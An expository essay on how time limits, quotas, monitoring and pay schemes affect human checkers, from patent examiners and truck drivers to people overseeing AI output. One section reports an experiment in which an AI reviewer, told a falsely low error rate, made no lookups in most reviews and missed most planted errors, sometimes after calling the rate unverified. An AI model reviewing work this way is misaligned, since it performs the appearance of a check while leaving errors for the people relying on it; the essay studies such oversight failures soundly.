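*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) describes how the patent office determines the time examiners have for each application. Examiners earn credits for completing certain steps, and managers compare these with a quota every two weeks. The quota implies a number of hours per application, which depends on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. On average, an examiner spends 19 hours on an application, spread over several years. Each promotion cuts the hours allowed by roughly 10% to 15%, on the theory that senior examiners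 work faster.

Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts to study how having less time affects examiners' decisions. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, and matched them to the grades of about 9,000 examiners. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, so that differences between strict and lenient examiners wouldn't distort the result. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technology group, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better applications.

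The table shows the hours for two kinds of invention and the rise in the grant rate since the lowest grade studied, GS-7.

| Grade | Hours, AI inventions | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate (percentage points) | Rise after adjusting for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | | |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
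| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Overall, examiners granted 68% of applications, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. The rise appeared in all 37 technology groups that Frakes and Wasserman examined, although in a few the grant rate dipped after the first promotion.

Examiners also seem to have searched less. In the average granted patent, the examiner found 55% of the listed prior art and the applicant supplied the rest. The examiner's share was 5 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 2 points lower after adjusting for experience. This is a crude measure of effort, and it covers only granted applications.

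Rejections for obviousness became less common relative to other kinds. Obviousness rejections take the longest because the examiner usually has to combine several documents and explain why an expert would have thought to combine them. Like the screeners in Indianapolis who stopped looking outside the selected fields, examiners with less time seem to have cut back on the slowest part of the check.

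### The quality of the extra patents

A higher grant rate doesn't by itself mean more misses, because junior examiners may refuse too many good applications and stop doing so as they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman therefore looked at 172,103 American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Of these inventions, 44% won approval from both offices. That share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

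That gap is an average over all the patents a GS-14 examiner grants, most of which the same person would have granted at GS-7, so the extra ones must be much weaker. Suppose an examiner grants 54 of every 100 applications at GS-7, and both foreign offices allow half of those, or 27. At GS-14 the examiner grants about 73, and both foreign offices allow 43% of those, or about 31. Both offices would therefore allow only about four of the 19 extra patents. With the smaller estimate of a 10-point rise in grants, they would allow almost none. This assumes that grant rates rose by the same amount for inventions with foreign applications. The 7-point gap is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 3 to 11 points.

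The European and Japanese offices also make mistakes, and a rejection there doesn't prove that an American patent is invalid. Frakes and Wasserman call the comparison imperfect and claim only that the extra patents were of more questionable quality. Their critics reject the whole approach. In 2019, when the two briefed congressional staff on a later paper, IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* called that paper "infected with the 'bad patents' premise", though it described the conclusion about examiners' time as "seemingly innocuous". The objection is partly fair, because the 2017 study assumes that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. But if extra time only made examiners refuse good inventions, the foreign offices should have allowed the extra patents about as often as the others.

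### Experience, supervision and pay

By the time a promotion cuts their hours, examiners have also gained experience and might have become more lenient or bored. But they spend different lengths of time in each grade, which lets Frakes and Wasserman separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. The grant rate jumps at promotion and eventually falls as the examiner stays in the new grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, it is more than 5 percentage points lower than when the examiner entered that grade. Most likely, examiners get better at building rejections with practice, and each cut in hours sets them back.

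Lighter supervision is harder to rule out as the cause of the rise in grants. At the last two promotions in the table, examiners gain the right to issue decisions without a senior colleague's signature, so the study could be evidence about oversight instead of time. However, by the first GS-13 stage, before any formal change in that authority, the grant rate had already risen by 14.8 of the eventual 18.6 points, or by 6.6 of 10.3 after adjusting for experience.

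Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that supervisors may also have informally become less strict at the earlier promotions, but reply that supervisors would then have had to relax at each promotion and slowly become stricter again, which seems odd. Shirking should also have reduced every kind of rejection, whereas the time-consuming obviousness rejections fell the most.

Higher pay doesn't fit the pattern either, because examiners get raises within a grade without losing hours, and their grant rates don't keep rising. The office also doesn't seem to promote examiners for granting patents readily, since those it promoted fastest were stricter than average. Frakes and Wasserman also checked two facts that examiners can't influence, the size of the applicant and whether the applicant had already filed abroad, and found that neither changed much with promotion.

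Together, these findings are the best evidence so far that having less time makes checkers miss more. The people studied already worked under a quota, so the findings don't show whether a quota does harm when checkers have plenty of time. Their checks also took many hours, and a pharmacist comparing two pictures of a pill may respond differently to time pressure.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner. Applicants would wait longer unless the office hired more people. The legal scholar Mark Lemley has argued that few patents lead to a lawsuit, so it may be cheaper to let courts deal with the bad ones than to give examiners more time. But by Frakes and Wasserman's rough calculation, savings on litigation would more than cover the examiners' extra pay.

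### Examiners' complaints and the office's own measures

For *Intellectual Property* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners. The examiners said they put output ahead of quality, and in most groups they said they often didn't finish a thorough search. One said, "Asking for additional time in my art unit is a cardinal sin." An art unit is a team of examiners in one field.

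Examiners in every group also described working unpaid hours or during paid leave to meet their targets, so the official hours are a poor record of the time they spend. If senior examiners do more unpaid work, promotion cuts their actual time by less than the table shows, and each lost hour does more damage.

The office also reviewed quality, but its formula for an examiner's error rate made the review hard to fail. Supervisors had to examine at least two decisions per examiner each quarter, or about 6% of the total, and could choose which ones. The office divided the number of reviewed decisions with a clear error by all the decisions the examiner had issued. If every reviewed decision contained a clear error, the recorded rate would be about 6%, and GAO found that the examiner could still pass on quality.

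In 2019 the office decided to give examiners about 9% more time on average. It says the number of decisions that failed to meet legal requirements fell by 27% between 2020 and 2023. This fits Frakes and Wasserman's result, but the comparison starts after the 2019 decision and uses a count of bad decisions, not a rate. GAO noted that the office had never rigorously evaluated the change. Officials told GAO that adding even more time would bring diminishing returns and that surveys showed applicants were satisfied. But applicants want patents, so they have little reason to complain about an examiner who grants too many.

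### Higher targets and AI search

USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) explains how examiners' output is scored. The office converts each finished step into the hours it should have taken, adds them up and divides by the hours the examiner spent on examination. Someone with 72.7 hours of credit for 69 hours of work scores 105%. In October 2025 the office raised the score required for a "fully successful" rating from 95% to 100%. Examiners in the top grade, GS-15, must also now produce 45% more per hour than those at GS-12, up from 35%.

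An examiner who barely met the old standard therefore has 5% less time per application, or almost 12% less at GS-15. If grant rates respond to this cut as they did to promotions, they would rise by about 1 percentage point for most such examiners and by 2 to 3.5 points at GS-15. Examiners who were already well above the target may not change.

The office also added some protection for quality. Quality now counts for 40% of an examiner's rating, up from 30%, although output's share rose by the same amount. Supervisors must study at least four decisions per examiner each quarter instead of two, and must quickly review every first decision by senior examiners. Those quick reviews may miss many of the doubtful grants, because examiners usually reject at least part of an application at first and grant the patent only after the applicant amends it. Supervisors also have more to check than before.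 In *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025), some examiners said that quality would slip. They had little power to resist the new plan, since they had lost their union rights a month before it appeared, according to the legal blog Patently-O (2025).

AI could make up for the lost time if it found prior art faster. Since at least 2022, the office has had an AI tool that looks for similar documents, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026). By September 2023, examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries with the office's AI search features. But GAO found that the office had counted the queries without testing whether examiners found better prior art. In the office's 2023 surveys, examiners said the AI tools made their work slower and weren't yet useful. Those complaints may be out of date, given how much AI has improved since.

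In a newer pilot, software searches before the examination starts and sends the applicant up to ten ranked documents. IPWatchdog had counted only 169 petitions to take part by mid-April 2026. *First Step Toward AI-Driven Patent Examination*, by the law firm Vorys, explains that the software doesn't judge whether the invention deserves a patent and that the office tells examiners to treat its results like any other documents in their search files. Examiners could still rely on the list and miss what it leaves out. In October 2026 the acting patents commissioner, Barry Schindler, said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten review to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*).

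The early results are mixed. In April 2026, USPTO (2026) announced that for the first time in nearly a decade, examiners had issued more first decisions that fiscal year than the office had received new applications. The office also said it was improving quality. In November, GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* reported that the backlog of unexamined applications had fallen from about 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026, while the average wait for a final decision had risen by 11%. Examiners may be putting off the later steps, which together earn them less credit than a first decision, though a wave of old cases would have a similar effect. GAO also warned that higher targets and less training could drive examiners away and reduce quality. It didn't report whether the share of invalid patents had changed.

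### Electronic logs in trucks

Federal rules limit how long truck drivers may work, to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. A driver may drive for at most 11 hours a day, as Automotive Fleet's *The Unintended Consequences of the ELD Mandate* explains. Truckers, their employers and their customers had been getting around the limits since the 1930s, according to Levinson's *‘Data Driven’ Review*.

In 2012 Congress required long-distance drivers to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time to the minute. The mandate took effect in December 2017, strict enforcement began in April 2018, and the last exemptions for older devices ended in 2019. The limits on driving time didn't change. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year.

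Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, tested this using federal records that included about four million roadside inspections. Drivers obeyed the hours rules more often after the mandate. The most serious violations fell by roughly 36% soon after it took effect and by more than 50% under strict enforcement, according to EHS Today's article on the analysis, *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019).

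Crashes rose by 11.6% among drivers who own and operate a single truck and by 9% among firms with two to 20 trucks, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. Inspectors also recorded more unsafe driving, such as speeding, at firms of every size, with larger increases at the small and medium-sized firms that hadn't used the devices before.

The probable reason is that many drivers earn more by covering more miles. A driver who used to average 60 miles an hour for 12 hours has to average more than 65 to cover the same distance in 11. Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement, a term from criminology that means people prevented from breaking one rule may break another instead. Economists who study effort across several tasks predict much the same when an employer measures only one of them.

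The evidence for the extra crashes is weaker than the evidence for better compliance. Crashes are rare and depend on traffic, weather and freight volume, and freight was booming in 2018. Large firms that already had the devices are a useful comparison because they faced the same roads and economy, but small firms may have taken on more new drivers during the boom. Balthrop cautiously concluded that the mandate "did not immediately achieve its goal of reducing accidents". The government couldn't confirm that it had improved safety either, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

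The mandate is also an imperfect test of monitoring because it cut the working time of drivers who had been breaking the limits. The speeding may have been a response to that lost time. A better test would look at drivers who had always kept to 11 hours, since for them only the monitoring changed. Employers may also have added their own monitoring. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* describes how companies that had to buy the devices used them as a base for tracking drivers more broadly.

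Truck drivers aren't checkers, and their electronic logs enforce a maximum number of hours, while a quota sets a minimum amount of work. But CVS pharmacists allegedly did something similar when they were short of time, recording calls to doctors that they hadn't made.

### Pooled studies of electronic monitoring

A driver's log covers one behaviour in one industry. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 94 groups of workers and experimental participants, totalling 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring increased stress however organisations carried it out, although people had more positive attitudes when it was open and less invasive.

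Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached similar conclusions from 70 samples. They report their results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as slacking or breaking rules | 0.09 |

Monitoring has a small effect on stress. If software monitored half of a workforce, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring had no effect.

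An average effect of zero on performance could combine gains on easy tasks with losses on complex ones, the pattern described in the 2021 review of monitoring research. A single study can also miss a loss if it measures finished work but not mistakes. The trucking mandate would look like a success in a study that measured only compliance with the hours rules.

The studies behind these averages measured performance in many ways, from the amount of work people finished to the quality of their phone calls. Neither analysis appears to separately estimate effects on checking tasks or miss rates. The averages are therefore good evidence that monitoring doesn't generally make people work better, but weak evidence about whether a monitored pharmacist or screener catches fewer errors.

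### Feedback, control and algorithms

The effect of monitoring probably depends on how managers use the data. Carroll (2006) pooled studies of electronic monitoring used to give workers feedback and found that more monitoring went with better performance. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye?*, found that call-centre employees' calls were of higher quality when supervisors assessed them more often.

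Call quality is closer to careful checking than the number of finished calls is, so this is some of the more relevant evidence in favour of monitoring. But supervisors who assess people often may also be better at training them. Carroll's analysis is old and covers only one use of monitoring, so its result may differ from the later averages of zero because of the feedback or because it drew on different studies.

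The effects of monitoring may also depend on whether a person or an algorithm does it. The psychologists Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek compared the two in four experiments published in 2024. In two, participants came up with ideas while either a person or an AI supposedly monitored and evaluated them. Those monitored by the AI did worse and complained more about the monitoring. In another, people imagined working in a call centre and were more inclined to resist monitoring by an algorithm than by a human. They felt less loss of autonomy and were less inclined to resist when told that the algorithm was meant to help them improve instead of to evaluate them.

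Generating ideas or imagining a job for a few minutes isn't much like spending years looking for errors. The results still suggest that an employer could reduce the harm by using the data for coaching and not for performance ratings. Useful coaching for checkers would also need different data. A call-centre supervisor can replay a call to hear what went wrong, but a dashboard showing that a cervical screener finished 94 slides against a target of 90 doesn't show which slides to look at again.

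## Economic models of how much a checker checks

A screener whose dashboard shows only finished slides has a reason to hurry but no matching reason to be careful. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention between something the employer can measure and something it can't, and shows that rewarding the measured part draws attention away from the rest. Its examples include teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, and factory workers who are paid per piece and let quality slip. Most checkers are in a similar position, because employers can easily measure their speed but not the errors they miss.

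### Paying for speed

For a worker who doesn't mind risk, the model gives a simple formula for the best reward for speed:

reward = B₁ − k × B₂

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more speed, B₂ is the value of a little more care, and k is how much care the worker gives up for each extra unit of speed. Suppose each extra slide is worth $10 to a laboratory, but the screener gives up care worth $7 to screen it. The laboratory should pay the screener $3 for the extra slide. If the lost care is worth $12, it should pay nothing.

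In a more extreme version, any time spent on speed is taken from care, and the work is worthless without some care. The best contract is then a flat wage, however accurately the employer measures speed, because any bonus for speed would lead the worker to neglect care entirely. This result depends on the assumption that people will do a fair amount of work for a flat wage and split it between speed and care as the employer asks.

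CVS pharmacists who allegedly skipped database searches that nobody counted fit the model well. The Indianapolis screeners fit it less well, because they dropped checks to meet a target that had no money attached to it, and the target alone seems to have led them to do so.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. A pharmacy could have one employee phone patients about refills, judge that employee by the number of calls, and leave the pharmacist to check prescriptions on a flat wage. An employer can't divide cervical screening this way, because the screener's speed and care are both part of examining the same slide.

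### A day under a quota

A quota of N items in H seconds leaves s = H/N seconds for each item. Suppose a checker who keeps looking at a faulty item has the same chance of spotting the error in every second, and takes τ seconds to find it on average. The chance of finding it within s seconds is then 1 − exp(−s/τ). Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, traces this rule to the theory of search that B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946. If the AI gets a share q of the items wrong, the number of errors that escape in a day is:

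N × q × exp(−s/τ)

The table shows this calculation for an eight-hour day in which 1% of items are wrong and an error takes 20 seconds to find on average. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Seconds per item | Items per day | Wrong items | Caught | Escaped | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 480 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 30 | 960 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 22% |
| 15 | 1,920 | 19.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 47% |

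Cutting the time per check from 60 seconds to 30 lets through nine times as many errors a day, because there are twice as many to find and the checker misses a larger share of them. The checker also catches more errors a day, so a manager who counted only catches would conclude that faster checkers were doing better.

A more accurate AI can offset the faster pace. At 30 seconds per item, the AI's error rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.22% for each patient to be as safe as at 60 seconds. At 15 seconds, it would have to fall to about 0.1%. Because the checker handles more items at a faster pace, keeping the number of escaped errors at 0.24 per day would require even lower error rates, 0.11% at 30 seconds and 0.026% at 15 seconds. All of these rates might have to be lower still because of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

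AI can also make errors quicker to find, which lowers τ. By the formula, the results of the hospital prescription experiment imply that AI help cut τ from 2.9 minutes to 17 seconds. But the experiment didn't test errors that the AI misses. If those still take 2.9 minutes to find, a pharmacist working at the faster, AI-assisted pace would miss 68% of them, compared with 45% without AI.

The model predicts that halving the time turns the miss rate into its square root, and earlier studies can be used to check this roughly. In the small experiment with CT scans, radiologists made major misses in 10% of cases at normal speed and 27% at double speed, compared with the 32% the formula predicts. In Indianapolis, where the estimated miss rate was 11% at the usual pace, the formula predicts 20% at the faster pace, which matches the estimate. Neither result is a strong test, because both studies recorded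 few misses, the Indianapolis rates are rough estimates, and some of the CT scans may have had nothing major to miss.

The quota model fits two other cases poorly. Pharmacists in the main Michigan trial mostly used less than ten of the 36 seconds they had per vial, even though they missed 19% of misfills without AI. The model assumes that checkers use all the time they have. The programmers who checked an agent's code often reran the supplied example, which couldn't have revealed the defect however long they spent on it. For errors like that, the miss rate levels off well above zero with more time.

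### Paying for accuracy

An employer could try paying checkers for accuracy instead of speed. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this gets harder as AI improves, a problem they called the human–AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a checker would need 20 cents per item to make up for the effort of checking carefully, and careful checking catches 90% of the AI's errors. The employer pays a bonus for every item that turns out to be correct. Checking increases the chance of earning the bonus only when the AI is wrong, so it is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least 20 cents divided by the share of items in which checking catches an error, which is 0.9 times the AI's error rate. That is $2.22 per item if the AI errs 10% of the time, $22 if it errs 1% of the time and $222 if it errs 0.1% of the time. At a 1% error rate, a checker who approves every item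 without reading it still earns 99% of the bonuses.

If an escaped error costs the employer $500, checking at that error rate prevents an average loss of $4.50 per item for 20 cents of effort, but the bonus needed to get people to check costs $22 per item. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three things a rational employer might do instead: limit or delay the use of advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept its failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It also recommends AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look. The pill-recognition model comes close to this because it mostly confused pills that look alike.

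Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If the employer pays a risk-neutral worker a fixed amount per correct item, the expected payment must grow in proportion to 1/q, where q is the AI's error rate. The result also covers payment for a random sample of checked items. More elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for reaching a certain overall accuracy, have the same problem, because any payment based only on accuracy must grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

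For these elaborate schemes, though, the proof shows only that a risk-neutral worker's pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/q. When the error rate q falls from 1% to 0.1%, 1/q grows tenfold but its logarithm grows by only 50%, so the best scheme might cost much less than the simple bonus. Employers can also limit the cost by planting errors, because they then decide how often there is something to catch.

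The result also depends on the assumption that pay never falls below zero. If the employer could instead fine the checker $22 for each escaped error, a careful checker would pay about 2 cents per item in fines on average, and the employer could cover that with a slightly higher wage. Pharmacists already face something like a large fine, since they can lose their job or licence over a serious error. But a fine only works if somebody finds the error. If one escaped error in ten is found, the fine has to be ten times as large.

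None of the cases tests the paradox directly. The nearest is in Taiwan, where the hospitals' payments for suggestions to doctors came to less than a cent per prescription. It is hard to believe that pharmacists checked prescriptions for so little money. The model leaves out professional pride and concern for patients, which evidently motivate much of the checking in a hospital. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be true, but the warning is based on the theory, not on observation of professionals.

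### Choosing how long to check

Lijo uses the same detection curve as the quota model but lets the checker decide how long to look. A longer look takes time, but an escaped error takes more of somebody's time later. A sensible checker stops when another minute of looking would save less than a minute of later work.

In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair if the checker finds it, and ten hours to sort out if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI errs more than 0.85% of the time. The formula gives 12.3 minutes of checking when the AI errs 10% of the time and 0.8 minutes when it errs 1% of the time. In both cases, errors escape in 0.85% of items. A more accurate AI therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the rate of escaped errors until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

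In the quota model, by contrast, a better AI makes the work safer because the time per item is fixed. An employer could therefore set a minimum checking time so that improvements in AI lead to fewer errors. The model also suggests that a quota does harm only when it allows less time than the checker would choose, so a quota that is harmless with a good AI could be dangerous with a bad one.

Checkers can also misjudge how often the AI errs. If it errs 10% of the time but the checker believes it errs 1% of the time, the checker saves about 12 minutes per item but loses 33.5 minutes overall after the time spent dealing with the extra errors is counted. A checker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also models mistaken beliefs about AI, and argues that they help determine whether a better AI improves the combined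 results of the human and AI.

Even a worker with accurate beliefs may check less than the employer wants. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and who can then either check the AI's result or accept it unread. In the model, the worker has less to lose from a failure than the employer does.

In the model's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. If the effort of doing the task by hand subtracts another 4 points, the worker's average payoff is 0.5 points by hand and 3.1 from accepting the AI's output unread. A worker who is bad at spotting AI errors will accept the output unread, and the success rate drops from 75% to 65%. A worker with a checking skill of 1 on the model's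 scale will check the output and redo faulty work, which raises the success rate to 79%.

A small improvement in the AI can also make the results worse. If doing a task by hand lowers the worker's payoff by only 1 point, a worker who is bad at checking keeps working by hand until the AI's success rate reaches about 68%. The worker then hands every task to the AI, and the share of tasks done correctly falls from 75% to 68%. Huang and colleagues show that such abrupt switches don't depend on the particular numbers. They happen because the worker's payoff changes in a straight line with the share of tasks handed over, so the best choice is nearly always to hand over all of them or none.

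The model's main assumption is that the worker and the employer value success differently. This fits the software company, whose productivity goal covered writing code but not reviewing it. It fits naviHealth less well, because former employees said that staff wanted to depart from the algorithm and the employer discouraged them. The pharmacists in the pill trials had no choice about using the AI, so only the part of the model about checking applies to them.

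### When work piles up

A checker with a long queue has another reason to hurry, because every minute spent on one item delays all the items behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team whose members glance at each AI draft, estimate the chance that it contains an error, and decide how long to review it. They check a draft only if that chance exceeds a threshold:

threshold = θ / (κ × K)

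θ is the cost of using an hour of the reviewers' time, κ is their skill at finding errors and K is the loss from an escaped error. As the queue grows, θ rises and so does the threshold. Reviewers pass more drafts unread and spend less time on the ones they do check.

Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate this with a team that receives the same number of drafts in two periods, but riskier ones in the second. Risky drafts need more review and more repairs, so the queue gets longer and the threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. By their formula, review time falls from 19 minutes to none for a draft with a 20% chance of error, and from 46 minutes to 13 for a draft with a 50% chance.

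In this model, reviewers weigh delay against errors as a good manager would, and they are not lazy, tired or too trusting. Telling them to be more careful would therefore only lengthen the queue. More staff or less work would lower the threshold.

The same team can also have to repair the errors that escape. In another example, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few tasks take far longer because they require fixing an escaped error. When one task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42 because other tasks wait behind the long repairs. When nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the team without AI is close to overload, and AI cuts the wait from about five hours to three.

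CVS's triage queue closely resembles the setting in the model, and pharmacists there said they skipped past alerts because of the prescriptions waiting for approval. The Taiwanese hospitals also fit the model, since busier pharmacists sent doctors fewer suggestions per prescription. At the software company, a growing share of changes got no human review as the volume rose, though the steady revert rate doesn't suggest a surge in repairs. The model assumes that escaped errors return to the same team, which suits software better than pharmacy, where the patient takes the wrong pills home. The queue alone therefore gives a pharmacist even less reason to spend time preventing errors.

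Hiring may not keep up if AI lets people outside the organisation send in more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) starts from the limit that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the time reviewers have. If the required time grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Patent offices are one of the paper's main examples. Japan's received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

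The theory assumes sustained growth that nobody can control, and Naito has not fitted it to data. It is hard to reconcile with the American patent office, where the backlog of unexamined applications fell in 2026. But the office had also raised examiners' output targets, which may have reduced the time spent on each application. The theory does not apply to breast screening, because a screening programme decides how many women to invite.

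### A test on AI reviewers

In October 2026 Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs written by a smaller model, each with nine figures from three companies' financial filings. Lijo inserted one wrong figure into some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up the true figures one line at a time, and a full check took nine lookups. Its instructions were to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it missed as 10 hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

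When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as that rate rose. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer made no lookups in three-quarters of reviews. The reviewer checked every line in 54% of reviews at 5%, and in all reviews at 10% or higher. The model had predicted a gradual increase, but the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. Partial checks would have been of some use, since a single lookup caught about a third of the errors.

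In another part of the experiment, 30% of briefs were wrong, but the instructions gave the error rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews and missed 9 of the 12 wrong briefs. It missed none when the instructions gave the true rate. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so all the misses came from not looking. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

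The results matter for organisations that use AI to review AI, as the software company did, but they are weak evidence about people. The reviewer had the costs in its instructions and often wrote out the calculation, whereas a pharmacist has to guess how often the AI errs and what an error would cost. The reviewer always found the wrong figure when it made nine lookups, but a person can look at the wrong pill and not notice. The reviewer also didn't get tired and had no supervisor or queue. The part of the experiment that varied the true error rate produced no wrong briefs at 2% and only one at 5%, so it couldn't test whether checkers miss more when errors are rare.

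People seem to adjust their checking in the direction the models predict. In interviews with Dissanayake and colleagues, people said they checked AI output more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced the result. But some hadn't noticed at the time that they were checking less. One realised only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". The models assume that checkers choose how closely to look, which this person doesn't seem to have done.

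## Accuracy bonuses and planted errors

Paying for accuracy should make checkers more careful if they decide how closely to look. It may not help if their attention slips without their noticing, and the employer may then have to plant errors so that checkers see them more often.

### Bonuses for accuracy

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) offered a bonus to online workers who checked facts in sentences from Google's chatbot. Some worked alone, while others had help from a second AI that searched the web and could display its findings, reasoning and verdict. The comparison covers 280 sentences on which the second AI had low confidence, and its verdict was right on only about 60% of them. Workers earned the bonus, which equaled their hourly pay, if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right.

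The bonus made little difference to workers' accuracy, and chance could explain the change both with and without AI help. Without AI help, workers judged 67.3% of the sentences correctly when they had no bonus to earn and 68.9% when they did. With the AI's search results and selected quotations, they scored 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it.

People working alone did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong when they could earn the bonus (67.1% correct, compared with 61.4%), though the difference was only just statistically significant. But the bonus didn't help people who could see the AI's reasoning and verdict. The published estimates imply that they judged only about 40% of those sentences correctly, with or without it. Workers took longer over each sentence when they could earn the bonus, so it seems to have increased their effort without improving their accuracy much.

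The all-or-nothing threshold may be part of the reason. Workers rated about 14 sentences an hour. If the bonus depended on an hour's work, someone who gets 70% right would have a 16% chance of earning it, and improving to 75% would raise that chance to 28%. The extra care would be worth about 12% of an hour's pay.

A different kind of bonus worked better in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 114 online workers looked for the exit of large mazes while seeing an AI's suggestion. Each person earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents. If the published estimate is in log-odds, as it appears to be, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions at one cent per maze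 would accept about 28% at 50 cents.

Both bonuses could roughly double a worker's pay, so their size doesn't explain the different results. People in the maze study got the bonus for every correct answer, and the same people experienced both rates, which probably made 50 cents feel generous. Effort is also more likely to settle the question in a maze, because anyone who traces the route will find out whether the AI is right, while a fact-checker can search for ten minutes and still be unsure. By this reasoning, a bonus should work better for comparing two pictures of a pill than for judging whether a dose suits a patient.

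Making the AI's suggestions easier to check reduced acceptance of wrong ones more than bonuses did. Some of the maze workers saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, so a wrong route visibly crossed a wall. On the same scale, seeing the route would lower the share of wrong suggestions a person accepted from half to about 8%.

### Paying people to think for themselves

An employer could also pay extra when checkers reach the right answer without relying on the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, people could accept the AI's suggestion or choose an answer themselves. The three groups had different pay schemes, each worth at most £1.80:

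| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for a correct answer of one's own | none | 3p | 6p, only where the AI was less confident |
| Accepted the AI's suggestion | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Photographs finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

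The flat bonus mostly led people to read the AI's suggestion, click the button to answer for themselves and enter the same answer. Some may have agreed with the AI, but several admitted doing it for the bonus.

Holstein and colleagues conclude that the flat bonus lowered accuracy and the targeted one raised it, and report both differences as highly significant. But each difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, chance would produce a gap that large more than half the time. The reported test statistics would make sense for groups of several thousand people, so the weighting in the analysis probably inflated the sample size. The changes in how often people accepted the AI's suggestion are far larger and don't have this problem.

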